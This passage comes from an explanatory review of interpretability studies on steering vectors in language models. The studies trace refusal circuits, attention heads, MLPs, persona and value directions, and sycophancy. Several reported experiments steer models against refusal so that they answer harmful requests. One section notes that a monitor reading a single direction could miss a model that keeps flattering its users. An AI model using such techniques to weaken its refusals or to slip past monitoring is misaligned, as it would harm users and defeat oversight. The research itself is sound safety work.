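To test this on whole answers, Cheng and colleagues let the steered model write but reset every attention weight, at each step, to what it was in an unsteered run on the same text. They then reset the value vectors instead of the weights. In two narrower tests, they removed only the added vector from the inputs to the value vectors or to the MLPs, leaving its indirect effects in place. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the steered models refused.

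| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention weights reset (QK) | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Values reset (OV) | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Vector removed from value inputs | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

On average across the three models and both directions of steering, resetting the attention weights caused a drop of 8.83 percentage points, and resetting the values caused a drop of 64. The two narrower tests caused drops of 47 and 45 points. An effect that passes through both a head's values and an MLP is counted in both places, so these figures are not shares of a total.

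The QK test has the same limitation as teacher forcing, because the unsteered run that supplies the attention weights also takes as input the words that steering has already produced. Little of the vector's effect comes from redirecting attention at each step, but those words may still redirect attention substantially.

### The steering value vector

Because the vector mostly affects what heads copy, we can work out its direct contribution through each head. Before attention, a layer rescales the state at each position. It divides the state by its overall size $r_j$, then multiplies each number by a fixed weight. Call the list of these weights $\gamma$, and write $\odot$ for multiplying two lists number by number. If steering adds $\alpha s$ at every position, the head receives

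$$\frac{(x_j + \alpha s)\odot\gamma}{r_j}$$

where $r_j$ is now the size of the steered state. Putting this into the formula for the head's output and separating the two parts gives

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\,(x_j\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\left(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\right)(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

Cheng and colleagues call $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$ the head's steering value vector. It does not depend on the prompt. The attention weights appear only in the bracketed factor in front of it, a single positive number, so they can change the size of the contribution but not its direction.

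If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions whose states both have size 2, the bracket is $0.7/2 + 0.3/2 = 0.5$, and swapping the weights doesn't change it. If the second state has size 4 instead, the bracket is $0.7/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.425$, and swapping the weights lowers it to 0.325. Where the head attends therefore affects the bracket only to the extent that the states differ in size. Sinii and colleagues give a simpler derivation that ignores the rescaling, in which the bracket is always 1.

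When the researchers reset the values, the models lose 64 points. The steering value vectors account for 47 of those points, or about three quarters. The rest presumably comes from changes that earlier heads and MLPs made to the state.

We can compare each steering value vector with the vocabulary, as if it went straight to the output. In Gemma, one head in layer 16 turns all three refusal vectors into directions close to words like "forbidden". For the next-token vector, most of this head's top 20 words are related, including "prohibition", "prohibits" and "forbid". The next-token vector itself has top words that seem meaningless, such as "httphttps" and the Italian for "disambiguation". A vector that seems meaningless when compared directly with the vocabulary can therefore still have a readable effect after the right head processes it.

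Other heads are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues show "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant" for a head in layer 17, but its full list of 20 words also contains "ciudad", "Allgemeinen" and "jButton", and picking three words can produce a theme from many such lists. A head in layer 25 gives words about harm for two of the vectors but not for the next-token vector. Another head in layer 17 works against the steering, since words about harm appear only when the researchers reverse the sign of its contribution.

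Models usually refuse with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" rather than words like "prohibition". One head in layer 23 promotes "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the first parts of negative contractions, but most of the readable heads seem to write the idea that something is forbidden or harmful. Later components probably have to turn this idea into the wording of a refusal.

### Why the attention weights barely change

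Part of the reason may be the way researchers steer. Leaving aside rescaling and position encoding, the score that determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$ is $x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top$. Adding $\alpha s$ at both positions turns it into four terms:

$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top + \alpha\, x_i W_{QK} s^\top + \alpha\, s W_{QK} x_j^\top + \alpha^2\, s W_{QK} s^\top$$

The attention weights depend only on differences between the scores of the positions $j$. The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$ and cancel, so steering can redirect attention only through the third term, in which the vector acts as part of the query.

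A persona feature that the model activates by itself can vary in strength across positions. If it is active on a threat in the user's message and inactive elsewhere, the second and fourth terms no longer cancel, and heads could attend to the threat because the feature is active there. QK may therefore matter more in ordinary text than its small role under uniform steering suggests.

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Given this result, they should leave out little of the effect of a refusal vector added at every position, but the result does not carry over to every behaviour. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found two sets of heads that compare the colour with the fruit. One set attends to "banana" when the two match, and the other when they don't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries was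 enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". With attention held fixed, this intervention would have had no effect.

Some steering methods also deliberately act through attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering the queries, which controls behaviour by rerouting attention, and finds that stronger steering more often draws attention away from tokens the model needs for other tasks. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring sparse features, can now help trace such effects. Its graphs for Qwen3 1.7B can include attention features and show which pairs of query and key features contribute most to where each one attends.

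### What the MLPs do with the vector

At least half of the strongest edges in all three models lead to MLPs, and removing the vector from the MLPs' inputs weakens its effect nearly as much as removing it from the attention values. Cheng and colleagues did not study what the MLPs compute from the vector, which they name as a limitation.

The derivation that works for attention heads fails for MLPs because they are nonlinear. Whether the vector activates a neuron depends on the rest of the state, so the same refusal vector can produce different MLP outputs for a question about poisons and a question about tax fraud.

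So the best understood part of the route is the part that is the same on every prompt. If a persona vector activates separate circuits for separate behaviours, it must combine with information about the topic somewhere, and the MLPs are the most likely place. Graphs built from features that imitate MLPs show the bias features in Claude 3.5 Haiku combining with poetry or law features in roughly this way.

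### Steering at other layers

Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer. Sinii and colleagues' work on reasoning vectors suggests that the choice of layer matters. However, when they trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to improve the models' mathematics, many layers worked about equally well.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. They tested whether a vector added at an early layer turns into the vector that training finds a few layers later. To do this, they measured the change that each vector causes in the state at later layers and compared it with the vectors trained at those layers. In Qwen, the change caused by the layer 14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the layer 15 vector but only 0.11 with the layer 20 vector.

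Low cosines alone are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since refusal vectors with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 shared most of their circuits. To address this, the researchers trained extra vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the original. These improved accuracy less than the original did, so an orthogonal direction at the same layer is not an equally good substitute. This makes separate mechanisms more plausible but doesn't show which components the vectors act through.

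The evidence is much better for the last two layers, where Sinii and colleagues traced the components and found that one vector mostly sets the opening word while the other relies on the final MLP. The average changes that steering made to the model's final state are consistent with this. The changes from any two layers before the last had a cosine of at least 0.75 with each other, whereas the change from last-layer steering had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Vectors from most layers thus push the output in a similar direction, even if they do so through different paths in the model.

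The two studies agree on attention. Adding the next-to-last vector to the queries or keys of any single head in the final block barely changed accuracy. In Qwen, adding it to the values of one particular head recovered all the accuracy lost when the vector skipped attention. No single head did this in Llama, where several may work together.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, 2026) and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) both found that several distinct directions can control refusal. In the experiments on Gemma and Llama, three such directions, added at one layer, reached the output through nearly the same edges. With a persona, by contrast, one direction produces many behaviours. So although several refusal vectors converge on one circuit,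 a single villain vector may produce power-seeking and dangerous medical advice through different circuits.

Cheng and colleagues checked how much their circuit depends on the data used to find it. They had four sets of answers, steered and unsteered, to harmful and harmless requests. Circuits found from just one set were also largely faithful, sometimes more so than the circuit found from all four. This suggests that the route does not depend much on the topic or on whether steering pushes towards refusal or away from it. The check is the closest they come to comparing behaviours, but all four sets concern whether to comply, and a persona affects much more than that.

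Steering value vectors would also complicate repeating the experiment with a persona. If a researcher adds one villain vector at every position, the direction of each head's direct contribution does not depend on the prompt, so it is the same for a question about politics as for one about medicines. The two circuits could therefore share many edges from the vector into attention values even if everything specific to each behaviour happened in separate MLP neurons. To find out whether the circuits share a computation or only a trigger, the researcher would have to compare how the MLPs process the signal they receive from the heads.

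## Does steering use the pathway the model uses on its own?

So far, researchers have traced refusal circuits starting from a vector they added. When a model refuses without steering, its earlier layers must produce what the later layers respond to. An added vector might join that process partway through, or it might cause a refusal by another route. The difference matters for persona features because researchers know them mainly through steering but want to learn about characters the model acquired in training.

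Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied this question for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the computation at a known trait direction and examined the two halves separately. At each token, they tracked the coordinate $z = v \cdot h$, which is how far the residual stream $h$ extends along the unit-length direction $v$.

### How steering can take another route

If the rest of the state is the same, a later component responds to an added vector exactly as it would if earlier layers had written that vector. So if steering only set the state's coordinate along that vector to a value it often has, and nothing else in the state mattered, steering would have to use the same pathway the model uses on its own. The pathways can differ if steering pushes the state outside its normal range, or if the natural behaviour also depends on parts of the state that steering doesn't change.

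Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching can push the state somewhere unusual. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later component reads it. The second is zero on both prompts, but would change the output if it moved. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (0, 0). A researcher now patches A's value into B along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

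$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v = (0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. The patch has opened a route that is normally idle, but the researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell the prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant parallel pathway, and found cases of it in choosing the right name and in factual recall.

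Their cases involve activations inside MLPs, where many directions have no effect on the output, and they argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. A difference in means should also contain little of any direction that is equally inactive in both groups. For trait vectors, the size of the added vector is probably a bigger concern.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured that size for function vectors, which are steering vectors made from the average output of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. They tested a Qwen model on putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then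 tried to restore the right behaviour by steering.

Steering produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The reference effect came from replacing the final token's state with its value from the correct prompt, at the steering layer and every later layer. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference in state between the two versions of the prompt at the steering layer. When the researchers scaled the vectors down to the size of that difference, the effect fell below 2%. Replacing the state at the steering layer alone also had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other vectors as large as the original steering vector, including one made for a different task, worked at least as well.

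These experiments covered one task and one layer per model, and changed only the last token of the prompt. So the model may well hold the natural task information at other positions or build it up over several layers. But the experiments show that a vector can reliably produce a behaviour without recreating the state that normally accompanies it.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does work through the model's own computation. They fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of a written state without changing the printed token. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the move, the answer changed to match. A similar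 test for a persona would be harder to score, because no exact rule determines what a villain does next.

### Five tests around one direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran five tests for each trait:

1. Change the coordinate and check that the behaviour changes.
2. Corrupt the coordinate and find the earlier edges that restore it. These edges are the reconstruction circuit.
3. Steer along the direction and find the later edges that carry the change to the output. These are the transmission circuit.
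4. Restore or replace only the coordinate, and measure how much of the behaviour changes with it.
5. Search for a circuit from the input all the way to the output, without splitting the computation at the direction, as a comparison.

The circuits come from EAP-IG and are scored by faithfulness ($F$) and ablation score ($N$), as defined earlier. A transmission circuit can have a nearly perfect score and still omit most of what produces the trait in an ordinary run, because comparing steered with unsteered runs misses whatever steering leaves unchanged.

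### Refusal

The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at layer 15 of 28. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored refusal by its log-odds at the end of the prompt, which are positive when the model is more likely to refuse than not. On 64 new harmful prompts, the average was 4.9, a probability of about 99%. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the average to −4.1, a probability of less than 2%, and removing it at every layer lowered the average to −12.6.

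The refusal experiments use several sets of edges, which are easy to confuse.

| Set of edges | Use | Size | $F$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction circuit | Restores the coordinate at layer 15 | 699 of 260,956 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Top-ranked earlier edges | Ablated to test restoration of the coordinate | 3,000 | – | – |
| Transmission circuit | Carries steering from layer 15 to the output | 8,000 of 194,117 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
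| Two-stage circuit | Joins the 699 edges to 10,000 later ones | 10,699 | 85.6% | 99.7% |

For the reconstruction circuit, the researchers corrupted the run by removing the direction at every layer. Restoring 699 edges (0.27% of the candidates) to their normal values recovered nearly all of the coordinate. These edges form complete routes from the start of the model to layer 15.

The 699 edges explain how the coordinate recovers from one kind of damage. They form a very small circuit, but it probably isn't everything the model uses to recognise a harmful request, because edges that carry only the words of the request may have similar values in both runs.

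The restoration test used a separate set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges from the same ranking, which did not have to form complete routes. The researchers gave these edges their values from the corrupted run, and the refusal score fell from 4.943 to −9.734. Doing the same to three random sets of 3,000 edges left it at 4.55 or higher. They then restored only the coordinate at layer 15, one number per prompt token, and left the rest of the damaged state as it was. The score rose to 4.099:

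$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = 94.2\%$$

Some of this recovery is expected because the researchers chose the edges for their effect on the coordinate. But the edges could also have supported refusal in other ways, and with the coordinate restored, the remaining damage lowers the score by only 0.8.

These effects don't add up, however. Removing the coordinate at layer 15 by itself causes a loss of 9.0 points and the other damage causes a loss of 0.8, but ablating the edges causes a loss of 14.7. The ablation may push the coordinate below zero, or the other damage may matter more once the coordinate is gone, as it would if the model had a backup mechanism for refusing.

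The 3,000 edges also affect whole answers. Removing the direction at every layer reduced the model's refusals from 94% of the harmful requests to 6%. The model refused 95% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal values, and 20% when only those edges lost them.

To find the transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered against refusal at layer 15 and compared predictions token by token, as Cheng and colleagues did. Steering reduced refusals from 98% to 3% on new prompts. When the change could pass only through the circuit's 8,000 edges, refusals fell to 9%. Blocking those edges eliminated the effect of steering. A random set of the same size transmitted none of the effect, and blocking it barely weakened the steering.

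So the model's own refusals also depend on the coordinate that steering changes. It's less clear whether the later layers use the same edges in both cases. The best available comparison would be between the 8,000 edges that carry steering and the 10,000 later edges in the two-stage circuit, which the researchers found by removing the direction from an ordinary run. They don't report how many edges the two sets share.

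### Does the split distort the picture?

A circuit built around a chosen direction could miss better routes that bypass that direction. To check, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the two-stage circuit with circuits from a direct search over the whole model. Both searches used the same corruption and refusal score.

| Total edges | $F$, two-stage circuit | $F$, direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
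| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The direct circuits in the table did not need to form complete routes from input to output, which should have been an advantage. The first direct circuit that formed complete routes and was about as faithful as the two-stage circuit had 21,605 edges, twice as many. When the model wrote whole answers, it refused 91% of requests with only the two-stage circuit intact and 52% with only a direct circuit of equal size intact.

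Splitting the computation at layer 15 therefore doesn't seem to leave out an important shortcut. This supports the choice of layer 15 more than it supports the direction itself, because the two-stage circuit passes on the complete state at that layer, and the coordinate is only a small part of that state. Both searches also try to explain what happens when the direction is removed, so neither would find a cause of refusal that survives the removal. Even with the direction removed at every layer, the model still refused 6% of requests in one test and 31% in another.

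For refusal, a direction known from steering reasonably indicates what the model is doing without steering, at least for this model and these prompts.

### Sycophancy

To study sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu gave the model pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other asking it to avoid sycophancy. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers extracted one direction at layer 15 from the end of the prompt, and another at layer 20 from the average state over the answer, as in the persona vector method.

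Steering the sycophantic model along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in behaviour between the two instructions. Steering along the answer direction closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%, almost the sum of the separate effects. The two directions may therefore act fairly independently, though the researchers also steered them at different layers and on different tokens.

The transmission circuit for steering along the answer direction has 2,998 edges, 4.3% of the candidates, with an $F$ of 91.6% and an $N$ of 99.7%. Full steering lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4. Steering with the circuit blocked left the score at 80.0. On these tests, a small circuit seems to account for the effect of steering on sycophancy as cleanly as it does for refusal.

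The reconstruction results are much less clear. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges restore either coordinate almost completely, but many of them end at the coordinate itself, so they can restore its value without explaining how the components just before it got their values. When the researchers required complete routes from the input, the prompt coordinate needed 16,451 edges. The answer coordinate reached an $F$ of only 77.1% with 14,656 edges, the largest circuit they tested for it.

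We should be cautious about comparing this count with refusal's 699 edges, because the refusal corruption removed the direction at every layer, while the sycophancy corruption replaced the coordinate with its value under the other instruction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu themselves warn against comparing edge counts when the corruption or the range of layers differs.

### Changing the instruction instead of the vector

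A more realistic comparison changes only the instruction, without steering. In this comparison, ablating the 50 top-ranked edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating 50 random edges lowered it to 72.0. But the top-ranked edges account for only 8.7% of the difference in the answer coordinate, so most of their effect on sycophancy may not involve the direction.

The researchers also searched for circuits from the instruction to the output, measuring the model's preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers.

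| Circuit | $F$ | $N$ | Normal sycophancy score | Only the circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,776 edges | 16.9% | 101.1% | 82.0 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 99,979 edges | 76.8% | 100.2% | 80.5 | 75.1 | 20.5 |

The model scored 22.8 with the non-sycophantic instruction. The smaller circuit is therefore necessary for the behaviour but far from sufficient. Reproducing most of the sycophancy took about 100,000 edges, compared with 3,000 for transmitting steering. This is partly because the larger search covers the whole model and an instruction changes much more than one direction. The experiment also had no random circuit of equal size for comparison, so some of the damage from ablating 100,000 edges may have little to do with sycophancy.

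The cleanest test of the direction itself replaces parts of the state. Take a run with the sycophantic instruction, $h^+$, and one with the other instruction, $h^-$, on the same answer. To replace only the coordinate, the researchers computed

$$h' = h^+ + v\,\big(v \cdot (h^- - h^+)\big)$$

Suppose $h^+$ is (5, 2), $h^-$ is (1, 4) and the direction runs along the first axis. Replacing only the coordinate of $h^+$ along that direction with the one from $h^-$ gives (1, 2). Replacing everything except that coordinate gives (5, 4), and replacing the complete state gives (1, 4).

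They did this at layer 20 for every token of the answer and measured the average per-token log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. Without any replacement, this difference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, a gap of 0.397. Replacing the coordinate removed 29.7% of the gap, replacing the rest of the state removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The remaining gap may come from later attention heads, which can still read the instruction from the prompt, where the state was unchanged.

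So the direction has a causal role, but most of the difference between the two instructions depends on other parts of the state. A monitor that read only this direction could show a drop in sycophancy while the model kept flattering its users through those other parts. Monitoring more dimensions might help, though these experiments don't establish how many are needed to capture the trait.

Even the comparison between instructions is limited, because the model was instructed to be sycophantic. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token. A model that flatters people because of its training, without being instructed to, might work differently.

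### Values with and without an instruction

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses on request. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including power, tradition and benevolence. Their main model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers collected 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots. The model answered them once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt telling it to prioritise a particular value. Within each set of answers, GPT-4o-mini separated those that expressed the value from those that did not. The difference in the model's average state between these two groups gave an intrinsic vector for the set with the empty prompt and a prompted vector for the set with the value prompt.

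The two vectors for a value overlap substantially. To isolate what is particular to each, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. They then steered with each vector and measured how strongly the model expressed the value, on a standard questionnaire with a six-point scale and in free-form answers scored on a ten-point scale. These are the average changes over ten values and five languages.

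| Steering vector | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without its overlap with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the part the two vectors share, the prompted vector kept about three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector kept about a quarter. This suggests that an instruction adds a good deal that is absent when the model expresses values unprompted. But in free-form answers both vectors kept about half, so the difference may have more to do with choosing options on a questionnaire than with values in general.

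### Sorting the neurons

Han and colleagues also looked for the MLP neurons that contribute to each vector. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. They projected these output vectors onto the plane containing the intrinsic and prompted vectors and kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections.

They sorted these neurons by the direction of the projection. One axis captures what the two value vectors have in common and, if they are equally long, runs halfway between them. The other is perpendicular to it and captures their difference, with intrinsic expression at one end and prompted expression at the other. Neurons within 30° of the common axis count as shared, and those within 30° of either end of the difference axis count as unique to that kind of expression.

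Shared neurons outnumbered both kinds of unique neurons at every threshold tested. Multiplying their activations by seven raised the average questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for the intrinsic-unique ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers doubled the activations, the figures were much closer (0.72, 0.64 and 0.47). In a smaller Qwen model, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score, although it raised the score in English.

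The label "shared" is stronger than the method supports. If the two value vectors are equally long and 50° apart, each is 25° from the common axis, so a neuron that writes exactly along the prompted vector counts as shared. The method also sorts neurons only by their weights, without first checking when they are active, so a neuron that is active only when there is an instruction could still count as shared.

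These neurons are also upstream of the value direction, so even if the same neurons were active in both conditions, later layers could respond differently. When another model described what the selected neurons respond to, only 5% to 9% of them had a recognisable connection to values. One of the intrinsic-unique neurons for tradition responds to the word "standard".

### What an instruction adds

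The parts unique to each vector seem to have different effects. Han and colleagues measured variety in the steered answers by the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. The full intrinsic and prompted vectors scored similarly, at 0.36 and 0.34, but without their overlap they scored 0.40 and 0.20. The part unique to the prompted vector pushes the model towards obvious words for the value, such as "achievement" and "goals", while the part unique to the intrinsic vector affects a wider vocabulary.

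One reason may be how the researchers built the intrinsic vector. Without an instruction, whether an answer expresses achievement depends a lot on the question. In their example, the answer that expresses it is about getting a higher salary, and the one that does not is about separating self-worth from productivity. The intrinsic vector may therefore include differences between topics, which could also give it a broader vocabulary.

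The difference between the two vectors matters more for reading traits. For each of ten values, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48, even though the values range from benevolence to power. An instruction thus seems to add some of the same signal whichever value it names.

Han and colleagues interpret this signal as compliance with instructions. Steering along the average difference made several models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also made two models somewhat better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, from 40% to 45% and from 46% to 52%. But on a test of simple instructions about format and keywords, Llama's accuracy fell from 30% to 15%, and Qwen's rose by only two points. Steering could increase compliance with harmful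 requests by weakening refusal, without making the models more obedient in general.

Its origin is uncertain too. The researchers suggest that training to follow instructions produces it, but steering with it also increased harmful compliance in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has not had that training.

Persona vectors probably contain some of this signal, because researchers usually extract them by instructing a model to show a trait. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with an existing persona vector for altruism. Its cosine similarity was 0.42 with the prompted benevolence vector and 0.31 with the intrinsic one. For the power vectors, the figures were 0.23 and 0.03. Power and altruism have little in common as values, so the prompted power vector's extra similarity may well come from the instructions.

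This makes it risky to infer a trained value using a vector extracted from instructed answers. If a fine-tuned model scores high on a persona vector for malice, some of the score could reflect a greater tendency to follow instructions. A model could also score low but be malicious in ways the instructed answers did not show. Extracting the vector from answers given without those instructions would avoid the first problem, if both groups of answers respond to the same questions.

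The sycophancy results suggest also measuring how much of the behaviour the coordinate accounts for before using it as a gauge. For a trained trait, a researcher could run the fine-tuned model and the original on the same text, copy only the coordinate from the original into the fine-tuned model, and see how much of the misbehaviour disappears. Neither study ran this test, since neither examined a model fine-tuned to have the trait.

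## How do persona directions turn other behaviours on and off?

A persona affects behaviours that have trait directions of their own. Researchers can find the refusal direction without reference to any persona, yet a villain might answer a request that the ordinary assistant would refuse. The persona could weaken the refusal signal, leave it intact but stop later layers from acting on it, or push so hard towards another answer that the signal makes no difference.

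### A compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that the refusal signal stays intact and a persona blocks its expression. They build on an account in which a model detects that a request is harmful, gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and then turns it into words. Zhong and Li study the last of these steps. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had studied how the model computes the refusal direction, and found readable features that feed it and relate to the content of the prompt.

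They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and computed the refusal direction as the usual difference in means. Their "compliant persona" direction is the model's average state when instructed to answer fully minus its average state when instructed to evade or refuse. They added the persona direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses in each class.

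| Model | Refusal | Bypass | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, steered | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen, unsteered | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen, steered | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |

An answer counts as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appears near its beginning. It counts as a bypass if it has no such phrase and at least one of two automatic graders classifies it as harmful. Any other answer counts as "degenerate".

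Many of the answers in this class are probably not gibberish, despite its name. A quarter of unsteered Qwen's answers fall into it, and both steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently. The class would also include a sensible answer that directs the user towards something safe without using a stock phrase. So the persona direction almost eliminates recognisable refusals in Llama, but fewer than half of the answers become harmful. Another grader scored how much harmful information each answer gave on a scale from 0 to 3, and steered Llama averaged only 0.61.

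### Gate or cancellation?

The persona and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal at layer 20, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona direction can't be suppressing refusal by cancelling the refusal signal directly.

That conclusion is too strong, because the amount of cancellation also depends on the length of the added vector. Suppose a harmful request puts the state 2 units along the refusal direction, and a researcher adds a persona vector that is 10 units long and has a cosine of −0.18 with that direction. The vector subtracts $10 \times 0.18 = 1.8$ of the 2 units. To rule out direct cancellation, the researcher could remove the part of the persona vector that lies along the refusal direction, then check whether the rest still suppresses refusal.

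This direction also may not represent a persona. One side of the contrast consists of instructions to withhold information, so the direction captures the difference between answering and refusing almost by construction. It may be another of the several directions that control refusal. Zhong and Li showed that their method can find directions for character traits. They used four pairs of opposites, such as hostile and patient, which had roughly opposite effects on the models' answers, but the compliant direction was not one of those eight.

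The study's control for specificity is also weak. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left refusal at 1.6% in steered Llama and 32.3% in steered Qwen, whereas removing the persona direction there restored most of it. But a random direction has almost no overlap with the persona vector, so removing it leaves nearly all of that vector in place and could hardly have restored refusal. A stronger test would add a random vector of the same length as the persona vector, to see whether any added vector of that length suppresses refusal, but none of the study's eleven conditions does this.

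### The order of the layers

Zhong and Li's main evidence comes from adding the persona direction at layer 20 and removing it at various layers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models refused.

| Persona direction removed at | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
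| No steering or removal | 97.4 | 69.0 |

They infer that the persona controls refusal in a narrow band of late layers, because removal works best at layers 20 to 22 and is much less effective at layers 18 and 24. However, the order of the operations explains much of this pattern. Removal at layer 18 happens before the vector has been added, so the vector arrives two layers later at full strength. Removal at layer 20 happens immediately after the addition and undoes it. For a persona direction $v$ of length one, added with strength $\alpha$,

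$$(h + \alpha v) - \big((h + \alpha v)\cdot v\big)\,v = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The strength $\alpha$ disappears, leaving the unsteered state without its own component along $v$, so no later layer receives the added vector. We can therefore conclude from the 96.8% that unsteered Llama hardly needs its own activity along this direction at layer 20 to refuse, but we can't conclude anything about how the added vector suppresses refusal.

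Only the results for layers 22 and 24 bear on that. When the researchers remove the direction after layer 22, two more layers have already read it, yet Llama recovers 88% of the refusals it had lost:

$$\frac{85.9 - 1.6}{97.4 - 1.6} = 88\%$$

So the changes that layers 21 and 22 made in response to the vector were mostly not enough to prevent refusal. Removing $v$ after layer 24 recovers only about half of the lost refusals in Llama and 17% in Qwen, presumably because later components have by then converted much of the signal into changes along other directions, which removing $v$ does not reverse. Later layers therefore seem to convert the signal gradually, and much of the conversion seems to happen after layer 22.

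Removing the persona direction at layer 22 also doesn't cleanly reverse its effect. In Qwen, removal raises refusals above the unsteered rate, but 12.8% of answers still bypass refusal, compared with 5.1% in the unsteered model.

These results show when the added vector takes effect, but they don't locate a gate. The experiment could not have revealed an effect before layer 20, since the vector is absent until then. If later layers use a vector gradually, adding it at layer 10 would probably produce the same pattern around layer 10.

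### Putting refusal back

Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction to models steered with the persona. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector, did not increase refusals, which stayed very low in Llama, at 2.6%, and fell to 23.0% in Qwen. Adding it at layer 22, after the persona vector, raised refusals to 42.8% in Llama and 69.6% in Qwen. Zhong and Li take this as further evidence that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal signal.

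The failure at layer 14 is hard to interpret because adding the refusal direction that early had other odd effects. One grader flagged 98% of Llama's answers as unsafe, but the harmful information in them averaged only 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 3. With the persona direction removed at layer 22, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 cut Llama's refusals from 85.9% of requests to 31.9%. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal experiments.

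The success at layer 22 fits more than one explanation. The persona vector may have blocked an intact refusal signal, or it may have cancelled the signal, in which case the researchers were replacing it. Adding refusal after the persona vector would help just as much in either case.

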